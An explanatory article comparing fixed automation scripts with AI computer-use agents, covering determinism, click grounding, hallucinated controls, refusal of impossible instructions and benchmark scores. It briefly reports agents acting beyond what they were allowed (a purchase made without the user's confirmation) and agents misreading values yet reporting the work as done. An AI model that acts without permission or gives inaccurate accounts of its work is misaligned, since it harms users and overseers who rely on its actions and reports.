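# Determinism and Adaptability in AI Agents That Operate Software

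## Fixed scripts and AI agents as two ways to operate software

Interface automation means having one program operate another through the screens made for people. The automating program clicks buttons, fills in fields and picks from menus as a person would. A control is anything in an interface that a user can act on, such as a button, field, link or menu item. Companies automate this way largely because a lot of software gives other programs no other way to operate it. An old accounting package, for example, may have a screen for entering invoices but no programming interface through which other software could send it one.

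For decades, people automated tasks in software with fixed scripts, which are lists of steps written or recorded in advance. Since 2024, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered computer-use agents, in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, reads the interface and chooses each click and keystroke as it goes.

Suppose a clerk enters supplier invoices in a web form with fields for the supplier, a contact address and the amount, a menu for the status, and a Save button. A script or an agent can take over this job, but they do it very differently.

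### How a script enters the invoice

Microsoft's *Exercise* for new users of Power Automate, its automation product, uses nearly this task, in a desktop program for an invented coffee company. The learner presses Record, opens the list of invoices, creates a new one, types an account (WingTip Cups), a contact address and an amount ($500), sets the status to Invoiced and clicks Save. The recorder turns these actions into a list of steps. For each control the learner used, it also stores a selector, a rule the script uses to find that control again, for example by its label, role or place in the page. The recorder names the three text fields "TextBox", "TextBox 2" and "TextBox 3", and the exercise has the learner rename them because a name like "TextBox 3" doesn't show that the field holds an amount of money.

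Office software of this kind goes by the name robotic process automation, or RPA. Software testers use the same technique to check that a website still works after a change, and call it test automation. Playwright, a widely used library for driving web browsers, has a recorder of its own. Playwright's *Test generator* writes code while the tester clicks, and prefers selectors based on a control's role, its text, or an identifier that developers put in the page for testing. In Playwright's notation, a script for the invoice form might look like this:

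```
await page.getByRole('textbox', { name: 'Supplier' }).fill('WingTip Cups');
await page.getByRole('textbox', { name: 'Contact' }).fill('b.friday@wingtipcups.com');
await page.getByRole('textbox', { name: 'Amount' }).fill('500');
await page.getByRole('combobox', { name: 'Status' }).selectOption('Invoiced');
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Save' }).click();
await expect(page.getByText('Invoice saved')).toBeVisible();
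```

Each of the first five lines pairs a selector with an action. The last line checks the result, much as Playwright's login example ends by checking that the browser has reached the dashboard.

A script waits a lot between steps, because web pages load in pieces and a click sent too early does nothing. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists the conditions for a click: the selector matches exactly one element, the element is visible and enabled, its position and size have stayed the same for at least two consecutive animation frames, and nothing (such as a pop-up) covers it. When every check passes, the script clicks and moves to the next step. If the time limit runs out first, it stops with an error.

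### How an agent enters the same invoice

An agent starts from an instruction in plain language, such as "enter the attached invoice from WingTip Cups", and a list of the actions it may use. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes a cycle in which the developer's application sends the task to the model and the model returns one or more actions. The application runs them in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this the agent loop. With the invoice, the model might receive a screenshot of the empty form, return a click inside the Supplier field followed by the text to type, receive a screenshot with that field filled, and go on to the amount. The model only specifies these actions, and ordinary code in the application performs them.

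To save time, the model can return several actions at once. Anthropic tells developers to stop such a batch at the first failure, because the model planned the later actions assuming the earlier ones would work. It also warns that its model, Claude, sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result, and suggests a prompt that asks for a screenshot and an evaluation after each step. The script above checks the result every time it reaches that line of code, whereas the model in an agent without added safeguards may skip the check.

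The loop has a compact formal description, which Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, take from the general theory of intelligent agents. At step *t* the computer is in some state *s*ₜ. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, a partial view of that state: a screenshot shows the window in front and leaves out everything else that is running. Given the instruction *i*, the agent then picks an action *a*ₜ according to its policy π:

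*a*ₜ ∼ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i* )

The sign ∼ means "drawn from". The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent's next action is drawn from that distribution. Most agents also condition on a history of earlier observations and actions, because the current screen alone may not show which invoices the agent has already entered.

### What an agent sees and how it names a target

The observation can take several forms. A screenshot is the same picture that a person would see. The DOM (document object model) is the tree of elements from which the browser builds the page. It is detailed but long-winded, and Sager and colleagues report that on realistic sites developers usually prune it before a model reads it. The accessibility tree is a leaner description, which browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software. Cloudflare (2026), which sells access to the tree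 as a service for agents, describes its contents as "roles, names, states, values, and hierarchy". In the format of Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the invoice form would shrink to five lines:

```
textbox "Supplier" [ref_1]
textbox "Contact" [ref_2]
textbox "Amount" [ref_3]
combobox "Status" [ref_4]
button "Save" [ref_5]
```

The developer's code attaches the numbers, and keeps a record of which element each one stands for.

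To save the invoice, the agent has to specify the Save button. It can use screen coordinates, such as 512 pixels across and 742 down, an element number, here ref_5, or a selector, as a script would. Playwright's *Snapshots* guide, written for developers who connect models to a browser, describes both element numbers and selectors as accepted. Matching the intended control to an actual element or position is called grounding. Some systems make this easier by drawing numbered boxes over the screenshot, so the model can give a number instead of estimating a position.

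An element number still works when the layout shifts, but only until the page changes. After that, the developer's code should return an error, and the model reads the page again. A click at a coordinate triggers no such error, because there is always something at pixel 512, 742, even if the Save button has moved. Coordinates are still the only option for much software. Anthropic lists drawing canvases and remote-desktop windows among the content that often has no useful entry in the tree, and Sager and colleagues find that the Windows counterpart of the tree is often incomplete.

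Developers and researchers disagree about whether agents should mainly read text or look at screenshots. Playwright's developers favour the tree because it uses fewer resources and is exact. Sager and colleagues favour screenshots because real sites often omit or garble the labels that text-based agents depend on, while visual conventions are fairly stable. They cite results from Mind2Web, a benchmark built on real websites, where text-based agents succeeded on fewer than 10% of tasks and image-based agents on up to 38%. This is weak evidence because the systems date from 2023 and 2024 and ran on different models, so the gap may reflect the strength of the models as much as the type of input. Anthropic's current browser tool supports both, and Anthropic recommends identifying elements by number wherever the page has a usable tree.

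### What determinism means

A program operates software deterministically if the same program, given the same input and meeting the same interface state, always issues the same actions in the same order. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a deterministic step as

*s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ, *x*ₖ)

where the current state *s*ₖ and the input *x*ₖ fix the next state completely. The interface state has to be part of the definition. A script that waits one second for a fast page and three for a slow one is still deterministic, because it met two different situations and applied one rule to both.

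Temporal, a company that makes software for running long business processes, applies the same idea. Its *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* counts a workflow as deterministic if every execution produces the same commands in the same sequence given the same input. A branch that depends on the local clock or a random number breaks this, and Temporal tells developers to keep calls to language models outside the deterministic part of the code. When Temporal re-runs a workflow against its history, it compares the kind and identity of a scheduled task but ignores the arguments, so typing 5,000 where the last run typed 500 would pass as the same command. That check is too loose for an invoice, so for software operation "the same actions" has to include what the program types and where it clicks.

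Agents do not meet the definition of determinism because they ask a model what to do next, which *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a paper on how to structure agent programs, describes as "sampling a control-flow edge from a probability distribution." Always taking the model's most probable output may not fix this. Mandl and colleagues note that results can still differ under settings meant to be deterministic, because of small numerical effects and the way servers group requests into batches. Recording a run doesn't make the agent deterministic either. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each response from the model and serves the stored copy on replay, so every replay is identical. An auditor can use the replay to reconstruct what happened to a past invoice, but it gives no assurance about future invoices, because the model will run live on those.

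Determinism is different from repeatable results. An agent might fill in the amount before the supplier on Monday, reverse the order on Tuesday, and produce the same ledger entry both times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of the paths that lead to them in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. A deterministic script can also repeat the same steps with a different result. If it runs twice on the same blank form, it makes the same clicks both times, but the second run leaves a duplicate invoice in the accounts.

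A deterministic script can also be wrong. Microsoft's *Record Power Automate for desktop actions* notes that a new recording repeats the values typed during the demonstration. If the author typed $500, the script enters $500 for every supplier until the author replaces that value with a variable. Consistent outcomes can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs scores 0.36, one that succeeds in half scores 0, and one that always fails scores 1, the maximum.

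Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as a limit on how much harm a failure does. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Their examples include a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. But determinism does not make a script with the wrong bank account in it any safer, because the script will pay that account every time it runs.

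### What each approach gives up

A script follows only the steps its author wrote. It will not choose to click Delete if no step calls for it, but it also cannot handle changes its author did not foresee. Suppose the invoice form gains a required field for a purchase-order number. The script fills in the old fields and clicks Save, the form rejects the entry, and the run ends with an error, or with no error if the author left out the final check. An agent can read the new label, find the number on the invoice and type it in. However, an agent can also take actions that nobody planned, such as trying to click a hallucinated control, which the model treats as present although it is not in the live interface.

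*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experimental comparison of robotic process automation (RPA) and agents in healthcare, reviews earlier research on office automation. In those studies, RPA scripts need frequent reconfiguration because page layouts change, while agents adapt more readily but may need more computing power and cost more at scale.

Fixed scripts and AI agents differ in whether a model chooses the actions while the task runs. Agents can also use code. OpenAI's guide describes a set-up in which the model writes short scripts, with loops and conditions, and runs them against the page. Each script is ordinary code, but the model writes new ones as it works, so they may differ from one day to the next.

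Researchers disagree about how much of that choice to take away. *LLM-as-Code* calls it a category error to let a probabilistic system control looping, branching and stopping. Mandl and colleagues instead ask which differences between runs survive into later steps, and let the path vary as long as a fixed check examines the result before anything downstream relies on it. Their approach seems right for the order of an invoice's fields, which does not matter. It suits payments less well, because a check after the money has left is too late. Mandl and colleagues themselves say that an irreversible effect may need control before it happens.

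Developers combine scripts and agents in three main ways. Some let the model choose every action but add guards, which are fixed tests that must pass before the system sends an action or accepts it as successful. Others have a model write a compiled workflow, a program that a deterministic executor (ordinary code with no model choosing the actions) can run many times. A third group also adds a supervising model that repairs the compiled workflow when the software it operates changes.

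## How an agent comes to act on a control that does not exist

Suppose the clerk asks an agent to save the WingTip Cups invoice as a draft. The form has a Save button but no "Save draft" button. Many accounting packages put one just to the left of Save, so the agent acts on a hallucinated control by clicking the blank space there.

Other mistakes can look much the same in a log. The agent may click Cancel after mistaking it for Save, or it may aim at Save and click ten pixels below it. In both cases the intended control exists. A sharper screenshot may help an agent that misses Save by ten pixels, but better aim won't help if there is no Save button. Then the agent has to stop, ask the clerk, or look for another way to do the job.

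### From the screen to the click

Shrinking a screenshot can distort an agent's picture of the form before the model processes it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists a maximum screenshot size of 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 megapixels in total for Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic's service shrinks anything larger. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 display is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 image, which makes it harder to recognise and harder to hit. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts up to 3.75 megapixels, so its screenshots need less shrinking.

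Shrinking the screenshot can also cause an arithmetic error. If the screenshot is a third of the display's width and height, the model returns (300, 200) for a control at (900, 600), and the developer's code has to multiply both coordinates by three. Code that skips this step clicks at (300, 200), which may be blank or hold another button, even though the model may have located the right control. Anthropic calls this kind of mismatch between image and coordinates the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions.

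Even with a sharp image, a model can misread the state of the screen. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sorted the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, into four modes:

- **Cognitive failure:** the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished.
- **Visual state misunderstanding:** it misreads what is on the screen, for example by treating a closed drop-down menu as open.
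- **Hidden operation blindness:** the right action stays out of sight until the agent does something else, such as opening a menu, and the agent does not do it.
- **Grounding error:** it picks the right target and the click misses.

An agent that misreads the screen can easily act on a control that does not exist. For example, if it treats an invoice's Status menu as open, it may click where "Invoiced" would appear, although the live interface does not show that option yet.

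Choi and colleagues had another model label the failures, and one task could receive several labels. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the model labeled 82.6% of cases as cognitive failure, 73.1% as visual state misunderstanding, 67.1% as hidden operation blindness and 27.5% as grounding error. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, hidden operation blindness fell to 8.0% and grounding error rose to 70.0%. They say this is because web pages usually show their controls openly but pack many small ones close together, whereas desktop programs hide commands in menus.

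Some controls do not appear in the agent's screenshot. Anthropic notes that certain drop-down menus belong to the operating system and are missing from a screenshot of the browser page. The agent cannot see these menus, although a person at the same computer could. Anthropic recommends that the agent use the keyboard or work through the page's code instead of clicking.

Patterns a model has seen in other software can also lead it to the wrong place. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for locating controls in several stages, describes a model that has often seen a three-dots menu used for "settings" and keeps choosing that icon even when the application uses a gear. The three-dots icon exists in this example, so the model chooses the wrong control, not a nonexistent one. On a screen without that icon, the same habit could make the model click the corner where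 the icon usually appears.

Developers can accidentally add to such expectations. Some agents retrieve screenshots from a memory of past tasks. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from similar earlier steps on OSWorld, the rate at which it misread the screen fell slightly, from 73.1% to 69.6%. But hidden operation blindness rose from 67.1% to 78.8% and grounding errors from 27.5% to 36.1%. They attribute these increases to irrelevant material in the old screenshots. Storing only a small crop around each past action reduced all four modes, and task success was 6.8 percentage points higher than with full screenshots.

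The model's last step is to write out a click. *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues) describes how UI-TARS 1.5, an open model built to operate software, writes a click's coordinates, such as (154, 154), one digit at a time. Any pair of numbers within range is a valid point on the screen, so the model can't use coordinates to report that a control is missing. To decline, it has to produce a different kind of output, such as an action that ends the task. If its list of actions has no such option, or its training rarely rewarded using it, the model will tend to give coordinates even when the requested button doesn't exist.

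### A definition and eight types

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, define a hallucinated action by comparing it with the best action the agent could have chosen from what it had in front of it. They write *s̃*ₜ for that information, which consists of the instruction, the current screenshot and the history so far. An action *a*ₜ is δ-hallucinated if two conditions hold:

π(*a*ₜ | *s̃*ₜ) > π(*a*\* | *s̃*ₜ)

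*Q*(*s̃*ₜ, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s̃*ₜ, *a*ₜ) > δ

As before, π is the probability that the agent assigns to an action. The best available action is *a*\*, and *Q* is the expected result if the agent takes a given action now and then acts as well as its information allows. The tolerance for small differences in *Q* is δ. An action is hallucinated if the agent prefers it to the best one and its expected result is worse by more than δ. For example, if an agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to clicking beside Save and 0.1 to asking the clerk, and asking would work much better, the click is hallucinated.

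Under the definition, an agent is not at fault for what it could not have known. If the accounting system has logged the clerk out but the form looks unchanged, clicking Save is still sensible, even though it will fail. Nobody can compute the best policy for a real task, so Jin and colleagues use human experts with the same limited view as a substitute.

This idea covers much more than hallucinated controls. Clicking Delete when the task calls for Save meets both conditions, even though Delete exists. Jin and colleagues therefore divide hallucinations into eight types, derived from agents' failures on two collections of recorded phone tasks. The first four types in the table are errors of perception, and the last four are errors of reasoning.

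| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Screenshot state | The agent misreads the screen as a whole, for example by acting while the page is still loading |
| Element existence | It treats a control as present when the screen has none |
| Element attribute | It mistakes how a control looks, what it does or how it works, for example by tapping a slider that needs dragging |
| Element relation | It mistakes where a control lies relative to others or to the screen, for example by choosing the wrong cell in a timetable |
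| Instruction | It disregards an explicit instruction for the current step |
| Context | It contradicts its history, its list of permitted actions or its own reasoning |
| Logic | Its reasoning contains a broken step |
| Fact | It makes up outside information |

In the standard example of an "element existence" error, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, was asked to return to the previous screen on a phone. It reported a back arrow in the bottom-left corner and tried to click it, but that corner was empty. Jin and colleagues attribute the error to the model's expectation about what such a screen contains. The model should have used the phone's own "back" command, which needs no visible button.

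A click on an empty corner can result from more than one type of error, so Jin and colleagues classify it by reading the reasoning the model wrote before clicking. If the reasoning names a control that exists elsewhere on the screen, they treat the click as misplaced, usually an error of relation. If it describes a control that exists nowhere, they classify the error as "element existence". This evidence is imperfect because their "context" type includes actions that contradict the model's stated reasoning, and their annotators could give a single case up to three types. They classify the opposite mistake, overlooking a control that is present, as "attribute", reasoning that the agent usually saw the control and misjudged it.

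### Rates before and after training

Jin and colleagues measured how often models hallucinate by using other models as judges, which they first tested on cases they had labelled by hand. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, named an accepted type in 81.4% of those cases. Based on its judgments, further training on 9,000 samples cut the hallucination rate from 57.5% to 25.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 54.5% to 21.3% for GUI-Owl-7B and from 41.3% to 21.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Two weaker judges gave similar figures for most models but put GUI-Owl's starting rate at only 39.0% and 41.8%, so its improvement may be much smaller.

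These figures do not describe ordinary use, because all three models are small (about seven billion parameters) and the test drew on queries that tend to cause errors. The rates cover all eight types together, so 57.5% is not the share of clicks on invented controls. Among Qwen2.5-VL's perception errors, mistaken relations were the most common, and UI-TARS stood out for ignoring step-by-step instructions.

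In training, the model first imitates 3,000 worked examples in which a larger model describes the visible screen, relates it to the task, decides on an action and then checks the action against its reasoning. It then practises on 6,000 samples and earns a reward for following this pattern, choosing the right kind of action and getting the location or text right. Making the model describe the screen first is meant to stop it from reasoning about a button it has only assumed is there.

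The pattern seems to help beyond the extra practice. Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell from 57.5% to 25.0% with the pattern, but only to 35.8% when Jin and colleagues ran both stages without it. Part of the improvement may still reflect familiarity, because two thirds of the training samples came from the same two phone collections whose failures had supplied the eight types. But some of the improvement carried over to different software. The same model's accuracy rose from 22.6% to 31.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding controls in professional desktop programs.

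### Wrong targets and near misses

In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) scattered icons at random over Windows wallpapers and asked small models to locate one of them. They knew every icon's position, so they could sort the answers into four types. A correct response lands inside the target. A "biased" hallucination lands just outside it, a "misleading" one lands on or near a different icon, and a "confusion" hallucination lands near no icon at all. Many of the errors were biased, and only a small fraction were confusion hallucinations. The target was always present, so the experiment measures how models miss real controls and can't show how often they invent them.

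The same pattern appeared on screenshots of real interfaces. ShowUI-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, hit the target 75.9% of the time, and 84.5% of its answers fell on the target or within 0.05 of it in relative distance. So more than a third of its errors were near misses.

It would be useful to detect bad clicks from a model's own confidence. Before it writes each digit of a coordinate, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Tao and colleagues examine the scores *v*₀ to *v*₉ for the ten possible values of the digit that most affects the position, such as the 7 in 0.71. They argue that if the model has located the target well, the scores should peak at one digit and fall smoothly on both sides, because 6 and 8 are nearly right when 7 is right. Their Peak Sharpness Score multiplies the height of the peak, *m*, by the average slope on its two sides and a constant.

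The formula is simpler than it looks. An average of step-by-step differences depends only on where the steps start and end. For any peak between 1 and 8, the score therefore reduces to

PSS = *m* · (*m* − (*v*₀ + *v*₉)/2)

This measure compares the peak with the scores for 0 and 9 and ignores the other digits. A model that scores 6 and 7 about equally can get the same result as one that scores 7 far above the rest, so it does not really measure the smoothness Tao and colleagues had in mind.

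The score only weakly separates correct clicks from incorrect ones. For ShowUI-2B, it averaged 0.59 on correct answers, 0.54 on near misses and 0.40 on other errors, with standard deviations above 0.3. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the averages were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The difference between correct answers and near misses was not statistically significant. A developer who blocked low-scoring clicks would stop many correct ones and let most near misses through.

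Cropping worked somewhat better. Tao and colleagues cropped the screenshot to 80% of its width and height around the model's first guess and asked the model again, which raised ShowUI-2B's accuracy from 75.1% to 79.0%. But another small model, UGround-V1-2B, fell from 72.0% to 66.4% at finding icons on phone screens.

Neo and colleagues looked inside a model to trace one kind of near miss. They gave the seven-billion-parameter UI-TARS 1.5 the easy task of clicking on the one coloured square in a plain grey image. The image divides into a 17 × 17 grid of cells, each 28 pixels wide, and the square filled exactly one cell. Over 1,445 images, the model clicked the right cell 413 times (28.6%) and the cell directly below it 837 times (57.9%). The paper's abstract gives a misclick rate of about 50%, but by these counts it was 71%.

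To find where the error arises, Neo and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the model's internal activity. Around the fourteenth layer, probes recovered the square's true position with an average error under 10 pixels, close enough to choose the right cell. The digits of the model's coordinates became highly probable only in the last two layers, even when they were wrong. The researchers also took internal activity from a run with the square in a different place and inserted it into the original run. Inserting it at the marker that opens the coordinates changed the first digit most in layers 21 to 25. So accurate information about the position is available halfway through the model, and the wrong answer seems to take shape later.

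A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it, and this result comes from one small model on an artificial task. Neo and colleagues suggest that UI-TARS may have learned from real interfaces that the clickable part tends to sit below the most eye-catching one, but they have not tested this. Still, their result shows how a log alone can mislead, because a click on blank space one row below a button looks just like a click on an invented control, even when the model contains a good estimate of where the button is.

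### How often models accept a control that is absent

Measuring directly how often a model invents a control requires asking it for things that are not on the screen. *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues) introduces a benchmark for this, GUI-HalluBench. It has 2,000 test items, half in English and half in Chinese, selected from about 5,000 phone, web and desktop screens. In about 40% of the items, the target appears with a look-alike, such as a tennis icon beside a table-tennis icon. In the other 60%, the target is absent. One item asks for November 17 in a calendar that doesn't show it, and another asks for a PowerPoint icon on a screen without one. The score for these items is the rejection rate, the share of absent targets that the model declines to locate.

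On the English items, Gemini 2.0 rejected 71.6% of absent targets, GPT-4o 69.4% and Anthropic's 2024 computer-use model 66.7%, so these models gave a position for roughly three in ten controls that did not exist. Models specialised in finding controls often did worse. UI-TARS-7B rejected 41.1% and SeeClick, an early model of this kind, 25.1%. Zhang and colleagues say that some of the specialised models have lost part of their general ability to follow instructions. The results fit this explanation, since training on huge numbers of examples in which the target exists does little to teach a model to reject absent targets.

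The test may exaggerate the problem, however. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues print for locating a control requires output that "must be only" four coordinates. A model that follows this instruction exactly cannot reject a request for a control that does not exist, so the rejection rate may partly measure how readily a model breaks the required format. An agent with an explicit "not found" action could do better.

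Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors come from poor parsing, meaning the ability to list the elements on a screen with their positions. Across the models, average parsing and average hallucination scores rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean that both rank the models identically). But the link is weaker for absent controls, so noticing that a control is missing seems to take more than good parsing. The correlation between parsing and rejection is 0.51 in English and 0.68 in Chinese. GPT-4o fits the parsing explanation poorly, because only 4.3% of the elements it listed on English screens matched a real one, yet its rejection rate was among the highest.

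The results of the two remedies they tried fit this reading. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to list every element before answering raised its English rejection rate only from 67.8% to 68.5%. Fine-tuning it, partly on 10,000 screens with examples of both kinds of error, raised the rate to 74.3%, and to 76.9% in Chinese. The training mix also contained 20,000 parsed screens and about 1.2 million samples from public datasets, so the 10,000 screens may not account for all of the improvement. After training, the model still gave a location for about a quarter of the controls that weren't there.

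### Whether agents decline when the control is missing

A related test, OSWorld-G, contains 564 instructions for ordinary desktop screens, 54 of which ask for something the screen cannot provide. Kwak and colleagues report that specialised models from 2025, including UI-TARS and JEDI, refused between 0% and 18.5% of these impossible instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9%.

They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a separate checker before the search for the control began. The prompt makes it write out its reasoning about the screen before it judges whether the instruction is possible. In this role it refused 68.5% of the impossible instructions and wrongly refused 3.3% of the feasible ones. Much of the original failure therefore did not come from poor perception, because Gemini could often tell that the control was missing when that was all it had to decide.

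A stricter version of the checker caught 78.0% of the impossible instructions but wrongly refused 5.3% of the feasible ones. On OSWorld-G, this comes to about 5 more correct refusals and 10 more mistaken ones than the milder version. The balance gets worse when impossible requests are rare. If 100 of 10,000 instructions were impossible, the milder checker would catch about 69 of them and wrongly block about 327 feasible instructions, while the stricter one would catch 78 and block about 525. Kwak and colleagues chose the milder version, which seems right for a clerk entering routine invoices. For irreversible payments, the extra interruptions may be worth it.

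In September 2026, Huang, Ju and colleagues published a larger test, ConflictGUI, in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* They took real phone screens with feasible instructions, had other models rewrite each instruction to contain one conflict, and checked the results by hand. Some conflicts are within the instruction, such as a request to click Delete to save a file. Others are between the instruction and the screen, such as a request for the red button when every visible button is blue. These are the closest to a missing control. An agent passes only if it ends the task and reports failure.

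The table gives success rates for four of the ten models. The last column gives the rates when the prompt told the model to check that the instruction made sense and matched the screen before acting.

| Model | Feasible instructions | Conflicts with the screen | Same conflicts, with a prompt to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 1.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 11.5% | 42.2% |
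| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Without the extra prompt, even the strong models hardly ever stopped. The prompt helped GPT-5 enormously without hurting its performance on feasible instructions, which again suggests that a model can often notice the problem but doesn't do so unprompted. The prompt barely helped UI-Venus, a model specialised in operating interfaces. Huang and colleagues read the agents' outputs and found that some agents never questioned the instruction, while others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but clicked anyway.

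An agent can fail this test without clicking on an invented control. If all the buttons are blue and the clerk asks for the red one, an agent might reasonably guess which button the clerk meant, but Huang and colleagues count this as a failure. They also report a "false execution" rate, which was 74.4% for GPT-5 on conflicts with the screen. This rate measures only whether the agent performed the same kind of action as in the original task, such as a click, so it does not separate a click on the likely intended button from a click on nothing.

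For models whose internals are open, Huang and colleagues went further than prompting. Their method, ConflictGuard, compares the model's internal activity on feasible and conflicting versions of the same instruction and extracts a direction that tells them apart. It extracts another direction that pushes the model from clicking towards ending the task. While the agent runs, the method measures how closely the current activity resembles a conflict and adjusts it:

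*h*′ = *h* + *m* α *v*

Here *h* is the activity in a layer, *v* the direction towards ending the task and α the strength of the push. The switch *m* is 1 if the resemblance passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Together with a prompt to check, this method raised the average success rate on conflicts from 6.9% to 58.6% across five open models, while success on feasible instructions fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. The switch is essential because with the push always on, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded on only 29.2% of feasible instructions, down from 76.8%. Developers who use a closed model through its provider's service cannot apply the method, because they cannot access the model's internal activity.

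ConflictGUI tests one step at a time, but in real work an agent may have to open three pages before it finds that the button it needs is missing. Huang and colleagues built 50 longer tasks of this kind and tested Qwen3-VL-8B on them. The agent stopped correctly in 2% of the tasks on its own, 12% with the prompt to check, and 36% with ConflictGuard.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest closed models in these refusal tests. Their developers have since released stronger models, so the low rates in the table may not hold for the leading agents of late 2026. But better general ability may not be enough to raise those rates, because GPT-5 handled three quarters of the feasible instructions but almost none of those that conflicted with the screen when it wasn't prompted to check.

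## How reliably an agent repeats the same task

The best computer-use agents now succeed most of the time on short tasks in ordinary software. A common test is OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks that the research group XLANG Lab released in April 2024. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented a revised version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can also run code, reached 90.2%.

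The research organisation Epoch AI found errors serious enough to invalidate about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, so scores on this test may have little room left to rise. Epoch AI also found that 15% of tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands, and that agents can do much of another 30% with commands and scripts. A high score is therefore only partly evidence of skill with buttons and menus.

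Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tests that skill more directly, using agents that can only view screenshots, click and type. On 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%. Agents lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. When processing an invoice, for example, an agent could type $580 instead of $530 and tell the clerk that everything is in order.

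### Longer tasks and two ways to score them

An OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 workflows that take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to read a company's instructions for submitting an expense claim, match receipts in an email account to charges on a bank's site, find the employee's details in an old report, react to an email that arrives while it is working, ask the user about an inconsistency, and submit the claim. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

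Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, the strict score is the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7%.

The two scores differ so much because a task with one missed checkpoint fails under strict scoring but loses only about 4% of its credit under partial scoring. If 41.7% of tasks earned full marks, the others must have averaged about 62% to bring the total to 77.9%, so Fable 5.1 did more than half the work on an average failed task. A partly completed claim may help a clerk who can finish it, but in an unattended job it may be worse than none, because someone has to discover what is missing.

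Scores from different runs are hard to rank against each other. The table shows partial scores for some current models under the settings their publishers used. "Offline" means a subset of tasks that work without internet access.

| Model | Partial score | Version and settings | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
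| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | OSWorld 2.0, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | OSWorld 2.0, offline, best of three runs | Google |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | OSWorld 2.0, offline | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | OSWorld 2.0, average of five runs | Anthropic |
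| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | OSWorld 2.0, independent run | Snorkel AI |

The OSWorld 2.1 figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, and the 72.6% from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Steel.dev collected the rest. GPT-6 Astra's score rises by about seven points when the benchmark version and publisher change, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models. Gemini 4 Argon's score is the best of three runs, so a typical run would probably score lower. The OSWorld 2.1 rows are the easiest to compare, but Anthropic's comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and gives no strict scores. Snorkel AI, which co-authored the benchmark, measured a strict score of 31.4% in its run of Claude Opus 5.

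An agent's score also depends on how many steps it may take. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

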